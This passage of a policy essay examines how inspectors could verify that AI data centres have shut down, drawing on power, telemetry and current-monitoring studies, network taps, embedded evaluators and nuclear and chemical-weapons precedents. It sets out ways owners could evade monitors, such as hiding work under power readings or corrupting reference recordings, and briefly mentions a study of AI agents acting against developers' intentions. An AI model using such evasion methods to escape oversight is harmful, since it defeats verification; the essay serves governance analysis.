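A closed data centre still needs some electricity for lights, pumps, security and perhaps disks that hold customers' records. If a large site keeps drawing 1 megawatt that inspectors cannot account for, it could be running as many as 1,000 chips. Inspectors would need to cut the supply to the chip halls and meter the rest separately. They would also have to seal or watch the backup generators, which at many data centres can power the whole site. Thermal cameras provide a second check, since nearly all the electricity a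 chip uses turns into heat.

If a site is shut down by unplugging its chips, inspectors also have to account for any chips that leave the building. Removing chips from their servers slows a restart but makes them easier to carry to another site, so they would have to go into sealed and numbered containers, like the fuel rods at Yongbyon. Destroying the chips would prevent their use elsewhere, but an owner who expects the shutdown to be temporary would be unlikely to agree.

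Some proposals for AI treaties would not help verify that a site has stopped. For example, Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to limit how much data can flow between groups of chips. Training across many chips needs fast links, but sending text to users does not, so the limit would hinder training and allow inference to continue.

### Sites that stay partly open

If exemptions allow some chips to stay on, inspectors have to work out how much computation those chips are doing. They can use a power meter outside the chip, whose readings the owner's software cannot alter. But the meter measures energy, and the energy needed for one operation varies. On the A100, the most energy-intensive kind of operation that Kimpson and colleagues measured used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive.

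The researchers used such measurements to calculate the largest amount of hidden work that a meter cannot rule out, even if the verifier knows what kind of arithmetic the permitted work uses. The worst case was 116% of the chip's declared capacity. (It can exceed 100% because a chip does some kinds of arithmetic faster than others.) In a trial, they hid 41% of capacity without making the meter readings look suspicious. Adding every further check and assumption they considered lowered the bound to 5.9%, but this requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, which nobody can yet measure reliably from outside. All the numbers come from one model of chip, measured with its built-in energy counter because the researchers had no external meter.

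The worst case occurs when permitted work takes up about 42% of the chip, because hidden work has less permitted work to hide behind below that level and less spare capacity above it. At 100% the bound is zero, provided the verifier can confirm that the permitted work ran. This suggests that exempted work should run at full load on as few chips as possible. For example, a company with 10,000 chips that may use 5% of its capacity for safety tests should run them on 500 chips and unplug the other 9,500. Spreading the tests across all 10,000 would be much harder to check.

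Other researchers have tried to identify the kind of work from its physical traces. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already report once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual AI chip), from laptop cards to the B200. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, including an idle chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated data to test metering a whole building, which would be cheaper than putting a probe on every chip. Training on many chips alternates about once a second between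 heavy computing and exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular pattern that software can track.

| Study | What it measured | Training in the open | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chips' own readings, nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy across all recordings | 43–87% detected in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected in the hardest case, at least 98% with an added rule |
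| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole data centre, simulated | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs detected over a day |

Detection rates are high in all three studies when nobody is hiding anything. The weak results come from hiding methods that were new to the detector. Hiding also reduced training speed by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on tamper-resistant reporting built into the chips, because the owner's software could otherwise forge a chip's readings. Such reporting does not exist yet.

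These tests were designed to find training at sites where inference is allowed, but a declared shutdown bans inference as well. That makes a fully idle site easier to check, because inspectors can treat any sign of computing as a violation without identifying the type of AI work. A partly open site is harder to check, because the permitted and forbidden work may both be inference, and none of these studies tried to tell the two apart. The building-wide detector would be least useful, since it searches for a rhythm that inference does not have.

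### A monitor that learns the permitted work

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tested an approach that suits a shutdown better. A verifier records the current supplied to the chip while it does only what the owner has declared. Software trained on those recordings then raises an alarm at anything different. The software needs no examples of forbidden work, so the verifier does not have to guess how an owner might cheat.

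Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 GPU and collected 23.4 hours of current traces. The declared work consisted of idling and two stages of inference, reading a prompt and generating an answer. Software scored how much each five-second stretch differed from the reference recordings and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive stretches scored too high. On the test day, Kimpson hid episodes of training lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes within declared inference. The monitor found all 188 episodes that counted towards the result, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, but Kimpson counted 47 of them as found because an alarm was already on when they started. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

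This is a very good result, but on a small scale. The model had 168 million parameters (weights), a tiny fraction of a leading system's size, and it ran on one chip. The one false alarm came during idle time, which made up nearly all of the 8.8 hours. Kimpson monitored less than half an hour of declared inference and had no false alarms, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour.

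The method depends on trustworthy reference recordings, which the verifier must make on the owner's machine. If the recordings leave out a declared activity, the monitor usually fails obviously. Without idling in the reference, for instance, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. A corrupted reference is more dangerous because the monitor can fail without any visible sign. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the recordings reserved for this purpose would exceed it. When training made up about 5% of those recordings, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed one form of hidden training completely and raised no alarms on declared work. An honest mistake could also cause missed detections. When idling was in the recordings that set the threshold but not in those the software learned from, the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

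A monitor that raises no alarm therefore doesn't prove that a site is complying. Inspectors would have to be present for the recordings and later run some forbidden work themselves to see whether the alarm goes off. Even this test can mislead, because the monitor with the raised threshold still caught more than 99% of ordinary training and so could pass it.

For a fully closed site whose chips must stay powered, the reference would contain only idling. Kimpson did not test such a monitor, but one result suggests it would detect inference. When the reference left out prompt reading, the monitor flagged every stretch of that activity. An idle reference should also be easier to protect, because inspectors could stop every program on the machine before recording.

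### False alarms across 100,000 chips

If every chip in a data centre with 100,000 of them produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, independently of the others, there would be more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. No team of inspectors could investigate them one by one.

Inspectors might be able to ignore single alarms and respond only when many chips are in alarm at once. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, about 32 of the 100,000 chips would be in alarm at any moment. Hidden work on 100 chips would raise that number to about 130, which inspectors could hardly miss.

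This works only if the false alarms are independent, and they probably are not. A software update or a hot afternoon could change the current in thousands of chips at once. In Kimpson's recordings, the software flagged 0.1% of idle stretches on the test day and 9% on the day after. A tenfold rise across a whole site would look like a large violation, and an owner who wanted to wear the inspectors down could cause such rises on purpose. Nobody has yet tested the method on even a few hundred chips. Until someone does, unplugging is the safer way to close a large site, and current monitoring is better suited to the few hundred chips that an exemption keeps running.

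### Taps on the network

Hidden work is of little use to its owner if the results cannot leave the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for every cable connecting a data centre to the outside world. The device would calculate a digital fingerprint of everything that passes in or out and send only the fingerprints to the verifier, to protect the owner's secrets. The verifier could later pick some fingerprints and require the owner to produce the original data and show that declared work accounts for it.

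The verifier could check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If the owner had misreported one record in a thousand, a random check of 3,200 would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there was. This makes taps attractive for partly open sites. They could catch a forbidden research project whose power use looks just like that of a safety test, as long as someone can tell the two apart by reading the text.

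Cankaya and colleagues have published a design but have not built the device, which they expect to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. It would stop results from leaving by cable, but it would not stop the hidden work. By the earlier estimate, 100 chips produce roughly 35 gigabytes of text a day, which fits on a memory stick, and the useful conclusions might fill only a few pages. The design therefore assumes that someone also guards the building to prevent results from being carried out some other way. At a fully closed site a tap is hardly necessary, because inspectors can disconnect the cables and seal the sockets.

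### Evaluators inside the companies

The hardware for monitoring AI is still immature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three rely on hardware: security features in the chips, network taps and physical sensors. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the hardware methods until research has advanced much further, while the methods that rely on people need little preparation. Their plan is also meant for rules on thousands of chips running for months, so a hidden group of 100 chips would be outside its scope.

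AI companies have begun to let outsiders work on their premises or with their internal systems, although for a different purpose. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise on the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. According to the report, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

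In October 2026 Anthropic went further, giving six METR staff much the same access as employees under the terms in its *An update on independent evaluators*. The company compares this arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation has an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

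Neither company created these posts to verify a shutdown, but resident evaluators could help verify one. With an employee's access, they can send the internal model a request and see whether it answers. They can also notice that programmers are still getting help from it, or that the schedule for the chips is full. They might hear about work the company had moved to rented machines, which a sensor in one building would miss. But six people cannot follow everything in a large company, and the company could keep a secret project on separate systems that ordinary employees cannot access.

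The publication terms matter more in a shutdown than in a risk assessment. In October, METR could still state its main conclusions about Anthropic despite the redactions. In a shutdown, the public mainly needs to know whether the models are running, but other governments would want to see the evidence before acting. Delays are a bigger problem, because the hidden chips would keep running while a company held back a finding. A verification agreement would have to let evaluators report a suspected violation immediately and publish the details later if necessary.

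Resident evaluators also depend on their host's consent, as the inspectors at Yongbyon did. A company that expelled them would alert everyone else, as North Korea did when it removed the seals. But a government that had taken a copy of the weights for its own use would not need to expel the evaluators, because access to a company's offices does not extend to a defence ministry's data centre.

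## Checking whether the declaration left something out

Seals, meters and resident evaluators cover only what an owner has declared. To find out whether the declaration left something out, a verifier needs records that the owner did not create for it, such as a supplier's invoices, a power company's meter readings or a laboratory analysis of old waste. The verifier uses these records to calculate what the owner should have and compares the result with the declaration. If the figures differ, the owner has to explain the gap or amend the declaration, and the verifier checks again. They repeat this until the figures agree or the owner can offer no further explanation.

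Often the totals do not add up and nobody knows why. The cause may be bad bookkeeping. A measurement that contradicts a specific statement by the owner is more serious, because bad bookkeeping rarely produces a false account of a particular event.

### North Korea: plutonium that did not match its waste

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and on 4 May it gave the IAEA its first report on its nuclear material. It said it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods at Yongbyon, in a single run in 1990. That is little more than 1% of a significant quantity. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste, and wiped surfaces inside the plant to collect traces.

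Plutonium contains several isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different weights. Their mix depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, so if everything had come from one batch of rods, the plutonium and the waste should have had the same mix. The two mixes did not match, according to an IAEA fact sheet. Some of the waste therefore came from plutonium that North Korea had not shown to anyone.

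Analysts also used the samples to date the work. The isotope plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. For every 100 atoms of plutonium-241 that remain, a sample contains about 5 atoms of americium after one year, 10 after two and 16 after three. A single separation run should have left traces of a single age. The analysts found several ages, which pointed to runs in 1989, 1990 and 1991. An IAEA account on a United Nations website confirms that there was more than one run.

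So the declaration was false, but the IAEA could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Samples show that a run took place and roughly when, but not how much fuel went through the plant. The IAEA might have been able to work that out from the rest of the waste, but North Korea refused a special inspection of two sites where the agency expected to find that waste.

The fuel in the small reactor offered another way to estimate the amount. North Korea maintained that, apart from the damaged rods, the reactor still held its original fuel from 1986. The reactor had been shut down in 1989 for long enough to replace many of the rods. Rods that had been inside for eight years would contain more fission products than rods loaded in 1989, so measuring a few hundred rods could have tested the claim. But a rod in the middle of the reactor builds up fission products faster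 than one at the edge, so inspectors needed to know where each rod had been.

In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the fuel without letting inspectors select and mark rods. *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reported a warning to the United Nations from the agency's head, Hans Blix, that the agency might soon be unable to establish what had happened to the plutonium. North Korea removed the rods in an order that destroyed most of the information inspectors needed. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, a defector who had worked in the separation programme put the hidden plutonium at 12 kg, or one and a half significant quantities. Inspectors never got the evidence to confirm that figure or rule it out.

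### South Africa: recalculating what a closed plant had made

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh, then took them apart before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That October it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material. The list included a large amount of highly enriched uranium but didn't mention that much of the uranium had been inside weapons. Inspectors had been checking the list for more than a year when President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons programme in March 1993. The agency then added weapons specialists to the team.

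They had to establish whether South Africa had kept any highly enriched uranium off the list. All of it came from one pilot enrichment plant near Pretoria, which had closed in February 1990. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a small enriched product and a large amount of depleted waste, and the uranium-235 that goes in has to come out in one or the other. If the records give the amount fed in, anyone can calculate the largest amount the plant could have produced:

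product = feed × (feed share − waste share) ÷ (product share − waste share)

Each "share" is the fraction of uranium-235. Suppose a plant took in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, and produced uranium at 90%. If its waste contained 0.45%, the product would weigh about 291 kg. If the waste actually contained 0.42%, the plant would have made about 325 kg. An error of 0.03 percentage points in the waste can therefore conceal more than a significant quantity. (These are round numbers for illustration. South Africa has never published its total.)

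The IAEA at first reported an apparent discrepancy in South Africa's uranium-235 figures too. Inspectors then went through the operating records for the enrichment plant's whole life and questioned the people who had run it. They had to allow for uranium stuck in the equipment and for long stoppages, including one after a chemical accident in 1979. In September 1993 the agency concluded that what the plant could have produced was consistent with what South Africa had declared.

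South Africa's government had invited inspectors to go anywhere, at any time, within reason. They visited the buildings where the bombs had been made and watched workers fill in two shafts drilled for nuclear tests. They also compared records of the uranium issued for the weapons with those of the uranium returned. South Africa had shredded most of its design documents before de Klerk's announcement, which made it harder to reconstruct the weapons work, but it had kept its uranium accounts.

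A result that is "consistent with" the declaration still leaves room for measurement error. The IAEA did not reach its broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use, until 2010. Reaching it took 19 years, even with a willing government, one small enrichment plant and good records.

A similar but much smaller case occurred in Romania. In April 1992 its new government told the IAEA that the former regime had carried out undeclared laboratory work, and asked for a special inspection. Inspectors confirmed that scientists had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in December 1985, according to a document in the United Nations digital library. That is 1/80,000 of a significant quantity, and routine inspections would probably have missed it.

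### Syria: a stockpile destroyed and a declaration that kept growing

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. Its declaration, submitted on 23 October, covered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to the OPCW (2023). The original declaration listed 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025), a website on Arab politics. The declared chemicals left the country in 2014, and other states helped to destroy them. The OPCW has verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

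The OPCW had confirmed only the destruction of what Syria had declared, but some people took this to mean that Syria had no chemical weapons left. In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to look for omissions. Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW when it created the team, noted in his foreword to Trapp and Tang's *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance* (2021) that the convention does not provide for such a team, but argued that it fitted the convention's purpose.

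The team compared the declaration with samples, interviews and Syria's own paperwork. According to Al-Bab (2020), Syria's records showed that it had made more of some chemicals than it had declared. When asked to explain a gap, the government at one point said it had used up 15 tonnes of nerve agent and 70 tonnes of sulfur mustard in research, which inspectors found hard to believe.

The OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team* page lists what Syria eventually acknowledged:

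- one more production facility and four more research sites;
- research on five undeclared chemical warfare agents;
- several thousand undeclared munitions;
- significant amounts of undeclared agent.

By September 2021 Syria had amended its declaration 17 times because of what investigators had found (Al-Bab, 2021). Each amendment made the list more complete but also made it harder to believe that the government had now declared everything. The Arms Control Association's *Syrian Chemicals Stockpile Declaration Still Incomplete* reported that samples had shown signs of three further undeclared agents. Chemical attacks had also continued. In 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on Al-Lataminah in March 2017, almost three years after the last declared chemicals had left the country.

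The Syrian government fell in December 2024, and its successor opened sites and archives. OPCW teams returned in March 2025. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), dated 24 May, reports the results. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information suggesting that more than 100 others might have been involved in the programme. By the time of the report, its teams had visited more than 20 of these, interviewed former weapons experts and taken 19 samples. Buried barrels contained a chemical warfare agent, and a second round of samples from them revealed another. In January and March the authorities handed over 37 boxes of documents.

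At the beginning of May, a team visited several undeclared locations on the northern coast and in central Syria that the OPCW considered a high priority. It found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the cache included rockets of the type used at Ghouta. By early June, Syria's envoy to the United Nations said there had been 32 visits in total and more than 60,000 pages had been handed over.

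Syria amended its declaration again on 15 June. It added a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites, according to a briefing to the Security Council in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). In August inspectors watched 42 aerial bombs being destroyed, the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction the OPCW had verified since 2014.

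Syria has cooperated, but questions about its declaration remain open. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany) reports that the OPCW had listed 26 unresolved issues with the declaration since 2014, and that 19 were still open on 29 June 2026. OPCW members lifted the penalties on Syria in July without accepting the declaration as complete. In the latest update, on 24 November, the OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, praised the government's help but said a team had found more suspected weapons equipment early that month. Ibrahim (2026) reported her remarks for Syria's state news agency in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*.

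The OPCW may never be able to confirm a final total for Syria. In January 2026, inspectors learned of 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo that had disappeared from where the authorities had reported them. Israel has bombed former weapons sites, and a regional war forced the inspectors to leave for several weeks in March. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect the country's declaration ever to be fully accurate.

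### Russia: certified destruction, then Salisbury

On 27 September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile, 39,967 tonnes of chemical agent. Inspectors had watched the destruction for years, and there is little reason to doubt the figure. On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had secretly developed. In April the OPCW's laboratories confirmed the identification and noted the sample's high purity, but did not say where the poison came from.

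Britain blamed the Russian state and said that Russia had made and kept small quantities of Novichok agents within the previous ten years. Russia denied this, saying it had played no part in the attack, had destroyed all its chemical weapons and had never run a programme under the name Novichok. Its officials suggested that Britain or another Western country could have made the poison. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin must have authorised the attack, a conclusion Russia also rejects.

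If the British account is right, even a very careful check of the declared stockpile would not have exposed the Novichok. The poison used in Salisbury fitted into a perfume bottle, while measuring the stockpile to one part in a million would still have left a margin of error of 40 kg. A chemist could also have made the agent in an ordinary laboratory after the declaration. Novichok agents were not added to the convention's lists of chemicals until 2020, so no routine declaration in 2018 would have named them, although the convention already banned them as weapons.

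### What made South Africa's account checkable

| Case | What the state declared | What outsiders compared it with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1992 | About 100 grams of plutonium from one run | Isotopes in plutonium, waste and surface traces | Declaration false; missing amount unknown |
| South Africa, 1991–93 | All its highly enriched uranium | Operating records of the only plant that made it | Consistent with the declaration |
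| Syria, since 2013 | About 1,300 tonnes of chemicals | Samples, interviews, state records, evidence from attacks | Repeatedly incomplete; 19 issues open in June 2026 |
| Russia, 2017–18 | 39,967 tonnes of agent | Poison recovered after an attack | Britain alleges undeclared agent; Russia denies it |

South Africa's government wanted to be believed, and it let inspectors question its staff and see its sites. Syria's new government has also cooperated, but its account remains incomplete after almost two years. South Africa had kept its production records and made all its material at one plant, so inspectors could recalculate the total themselves. Syria's weapons came from many facilities over several decades, and no single figure limits how much those facilities could have made.

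The cases do not show that better procedures would have made North Korea or Syria's former government cooperate as South Africa did. South Africa had already dismantled its bombs when it let inspectors in, and a state with something to hide behaves differently. A verifier can demand in advance that records are kept and totals can be recalculated, but it has less control over whether the owner will help.

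### A ledger for AI chips

AI chips nearly meet the requirement that outsiders be able to recalculate the total. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how few companies make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins processor and memory. The fast memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Each company has its own records, so a verifier could compare them. An Nvidia H100, for example, uses five working stacks of memory. If the memory makers supplied 5 million stacks for that model, Nvidia should have made about 1 million chips, minus any that failed testing. The memory serves the same purpose in this calculation as the uranium fed into South Africa's plant.

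A ledger would follow each chip from manufacture to sale, from sale to installation, and from installation to the power supply. The early entries would come from manufacturers and sellers, and the later ones from data centre owners and electricity companies. At present outsiders can fill in only part of it. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten reported these counts, based on data from Epoch AI:

| AI chips worldwide | Number | Share of total |
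|---|---|---|
| All chips in the count | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China, company not identified | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other small or unknown owners | 3.36 million | 17% |
| In facilities that Epoch AI has located | about 3 million | 15% |

About 4.5 million chips have no identified owner. If each were roughly as powerful as an H100, that would be 45,000 times the significant quantity of 100 chips proposed earlier. Outsiders mostly do not know which buildings hold even the chips with known owners.

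New chips would be easier to track, because inspectors could record each serial number at the factory and again on installation. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this tracking feasible today, and point out that if it works, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement begins. Chips already sold are harder to account for, as South Africa's existing uranium was. Manufacturers' records may not be independent, because a government that wanted to hide chips could pressure the firms that made them. This concern applies both to China, which makes some AI chips of its own, and to the United States, where Nvidia has its headquarters.

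### Why missing chips need not mean cheating

The 4.5 million chips are unexplained mainly because nobody has been required to account for them. Epoch AI works from public sources, and small owners have little reason to publish what they buy. The 15% comes from a search for buildings that covered only large facilities, and a fuller search would find more. Some chips are also in transit, in warehouses waiting for a power connection, or already scrapped.

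Nuclear accounts have had large gaps for innocent reasons too. In 2003 Japan said that the books of its Tokai plant, which had separated about 6.9 tonnes of plutonium since 1977, were 206 kg short, or more than 25 significant quantities. Within months, officials had reduced the figure to 59 kg, mainly by correcting their estimates of how much plutonium had gone into waste and how much had decayed. Nobody found a diversion, but the same gap could have concealed a theft, so the IAEA could not have dismissed it without an explanation.

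A verifier can account for chips more exactly than for plutonium, because chips can be counted and have serial numbers. Suppose a company's suppliers have sold it 100,000 chips. It declares 93,000 in its data centres, 2,000 in storage, 1,500 sold on and 2,500 scrapped. That leaves 1,000 missing, or ten significant quantities. With plutonium, a 1% gap might just be measurement error. With chips, the verifier can ask for the serial numbers of the missing 1,000 and ask what happened to each. The buyer should have the 1,500 chips that were sold on, and a recycling firm should have a receipt for the 2,500 that were scrapped.

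An honest company might still fail to account for a few hundred chips, especially if it bought them years before anyone asked for records. A contradiction would turn suspicion into evidence, for example if someone sent a chip to the manufacturer for repair after the company had listed it as scrapped. A ledger that balances perfectly doesn't prove honesty either, because a company could list 1,000 broken chips as working and run the working ones elsewhere, and only an inspector who tested the machines would notice.

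### Other records that could narrow the gap

**Electricity** is hard to do without, and someone other than the owner usually measures it. If the 4.5 million chips were all H100-equivalents running at full power, they would draw about 4.5 gigawatts. That is only about 0.1% of the world's electricity, so national statistics would not reveal them. Bills for individual buildings are more useful, especially alongside a company's logs. Suppose the logs show that 10,000 chips were busy for 60% of September. If a busy chip draws 1 kilowatt and an idle one perhaps 0.3, they should have used about 5,200 megawatt-hours. If the bill is for 6,300, the difference would be enough to keep about 2,200 of the supposedly idle chips working all month. Extra cooling in hot weather could account for part of the difference, so the verifier would compare the bill with those for other months and similar buildings.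 If the owner has private generators, there would be no outside bill, and the verifier would have to check fuel deliveries instead.

**Procurement** records can show whether an owner is still buying replacement chips, faster network equipment or more cooling, which a company that has switched its chips off no longer needs. Orders placed after the shutdown would be a reason to ask questions, and the sellers also have copies of the invoices. The check is weak against an owner who stocked up beforehand or hid only a few chips, since a group of 100 might need almost nothing for a year.

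Staff were important in the earlier cases because people who had worked in South Africa's and Syria's programmes could explain what the paperwork left out. Payrolls and duty rosters could show whether engineers are still on call at night for a service that has supposedly closed. These records are probably less informative for AI than for weapons, since a model can do much of the work that would otherwise need people, including running its own experiments. A small team on a hidden project would be hard to spot on a large company's payroll.

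Logs are the most detailed records and the easiest to falsify. They can show which model ran, on which chip, and who requested it. Whoever controls the computer can edit them, so a verifier would also want records held by someone else, such as a cloud provider's billing data or a network company's traffic records. When a company rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider's bill may be the best evidence, unless the provider is helping to hide the work.

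Past sales also offer a way to check whether a company has declared enough chips. At the earlier estimate of about 1,000 tokens per second from each chip, a company that had been selling 1.7 trillion tokens a day before its shutdown would have needed about 20,000 chips. A declaration of 10,000 would be worth querying but would not prove anything, because a smaller model or better software could easily account for a factor of two. A declaration of 1,000 would leave a twentyfold gap, which would be much harder to explain.

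North Korea's separation runs left radioactive traces that its engineers could not remove, and Syria's documents survived until a new government decided to hand them over. An AI company, however, could delete its logs in an afternoon. An agreement would therefore have to require owners to preserve their logs, purchase records and meter readings from before the shutdown, and to give copies to another party.

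## Finding sites that nobody declared

If a ledger comes up 1,000 chips short, a verifier knows that chips are missing but not which building they are in. In Iraq before 1991, the IAEA had no shortfall to alert it, because its accounts of Iraq's declared nuclear material balanced while Iraq worked towards a bomb in other buildings.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, twice a year. According to Thome (1992), who belonged to the IAEA team that went in after the Gulf War, the agency's only knowledge of Iraq's nuclear work came from those visits. Iraq had put some of its secret laboratories on the same site, close to a reactor that the inspectors checked, and had built others around the country. *The IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hirsch, 2004) describes how Iraqi scientists had tried to enrich uranium using electromagnets, centrifuges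 and chemical reactions. They had also separated a little plutonium.

None of the three methods had produced uranium fit for a weapon by 1991. But Iraq also had a faster plan, which was to take the highly enriched uranium from a safeguarded reactor at Tuwaitha. Before the war, Iraq was estimated to need at least four or five years to obtain enough material for a bomb. David Kay, a senior IAEA inspector, told the US Senate afterwards that it had been 12 to 18 months away.

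Even after its defeat, Iraq at first declared little more than the inspectors already knew. On 27 April 1991 it listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a plant that processed uranium ore. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq left out the electromagnetic enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Sharqat, and the site at Al Atheer where it was developing a nuclear weapon.

The old rules missed all this because they rested on a mistaken assumption about how a state would cheat. *Is the Additional Protocol ‘Optional’?* (2011), by the verification research group VERTIC, explains that governments expected a secret programme to draw on declared material or misuse a declared plant, so that careful checks of the declared items would eventually reveal it. Iraq kept most of its programme separate from those items, so the checks could not reveal it. The IAEA had the authority to request special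 inspections elsewhere, but it had hardly ever used it and had not authorised its inspectors to look for hidden work.

Some of the evidence was available at the time. Baute, who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, argues in *Timeline IRAQ* (2004) that the agency would have understood much more about Iraq's intentions if it could have combined a fuller declaration with published sources from the late 1980s and information from other governments. The reforms that led to the Additional Protocol of 1997 gave the agency the means to do this. Hirsch describes them as an attempt to turn inspectors from accountants into detectives.

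### The tools the IAEA developed

To take a swipe sample, an inspector wipes a piece of cotton cloth over a workbench or a ventilation duct, seals it in a bag and sends it to a laboratory. Work with uranium releases dust too fine to see, and cleaning rarely removes all of it. The laboratory picks out single particles and measures their isotopes. These particles can be as small as a thousandth of a millimetre across and weigh only a few trillionths of a gram.

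Inspectors measure particles one by one because an average would hide the enriched ones. Suppose a cloth picks up 99 particles of natural uranium and one of the same size that contains 60% uranium-235. The average is about 1.3%, but the single particle is clear evidence that someone has enriched uranium. Baute considers particle analysis one of the most effective tools in nuclear verification. But inspectors have to know which building to swipe, and dust can arrive on second-hand equipment.

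**Satellite images.** In Iraq, the IAEA used photographs from American U-2 aircraft from 1991 and added high-resolution commercial satellite images when they went on sale at the end of 1999. Analysts compare pictures of the same place over months or years, looking for new buildings, power lines, cooling pipes or fences. Inspectors also use the pictures to plan visits. The pictures show only the outside of buildings, and Baute found them far from enough to establish whether nuclear work was taking place.

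**Trade and procurement data.** A hidden plant needs equipment, and some of it comes from abroad. If an exporter reports a shipment that makes no sense for the buyer's declared industry, inspectors have a reason to ask about it. The reporting has large gaps, though. *IAEA Safeguards* (Goldschmidt, 2008), by a former head of the agency's safeguards department, gives the example of a contract that Iran signed with a Russian supplier in 1998 for laser enrichment equipment, which was to go to an undeclared facility at Lashkar Ab'ad. IAEA experts judged that the system could have produced highly enriched uranium if the supplier had delivered all the equipment. Goldschmidt wanted both the exporting and the importing state to report such transfers systematically. He also noted that the agency had no routine way to track sensitive equipment that a state made itself or removed from a closed plant.

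**Tips** come from governments, defectors and exiles. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had supervised Iraq's weapons programmes, left Iraq. The government expected him to talk, so it handed over many documents on centrifuges and weapon design before he could. Other governments also shared more intelligence with the IAEA once they saw that it led to discoveries. But people can exaggerate or invent tips, and some claims are impossible to check from a distance.

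**Route analysis**, which the IAEA calls acquisition path analysis, helps analysts decide where to use the other tools. They start with what a state already has, such as mines, research reactors and trained engineers, and list every technically plausible route from there to material for a bomb. On one route, the state converts uranium to a gas and enriches it in a hidden centrifuge plant. On another, it irradiates uranium in a research reactor and separates the plutonium in a hidden laboratory. For each step, the analysts ask what equipment it needs, how long it takes and what signs it leaves. If a state can already make the gas, it still needs the centrifuge plant, so they look hardest for purchases of rotor materials and for buildings with a suitable power supply.

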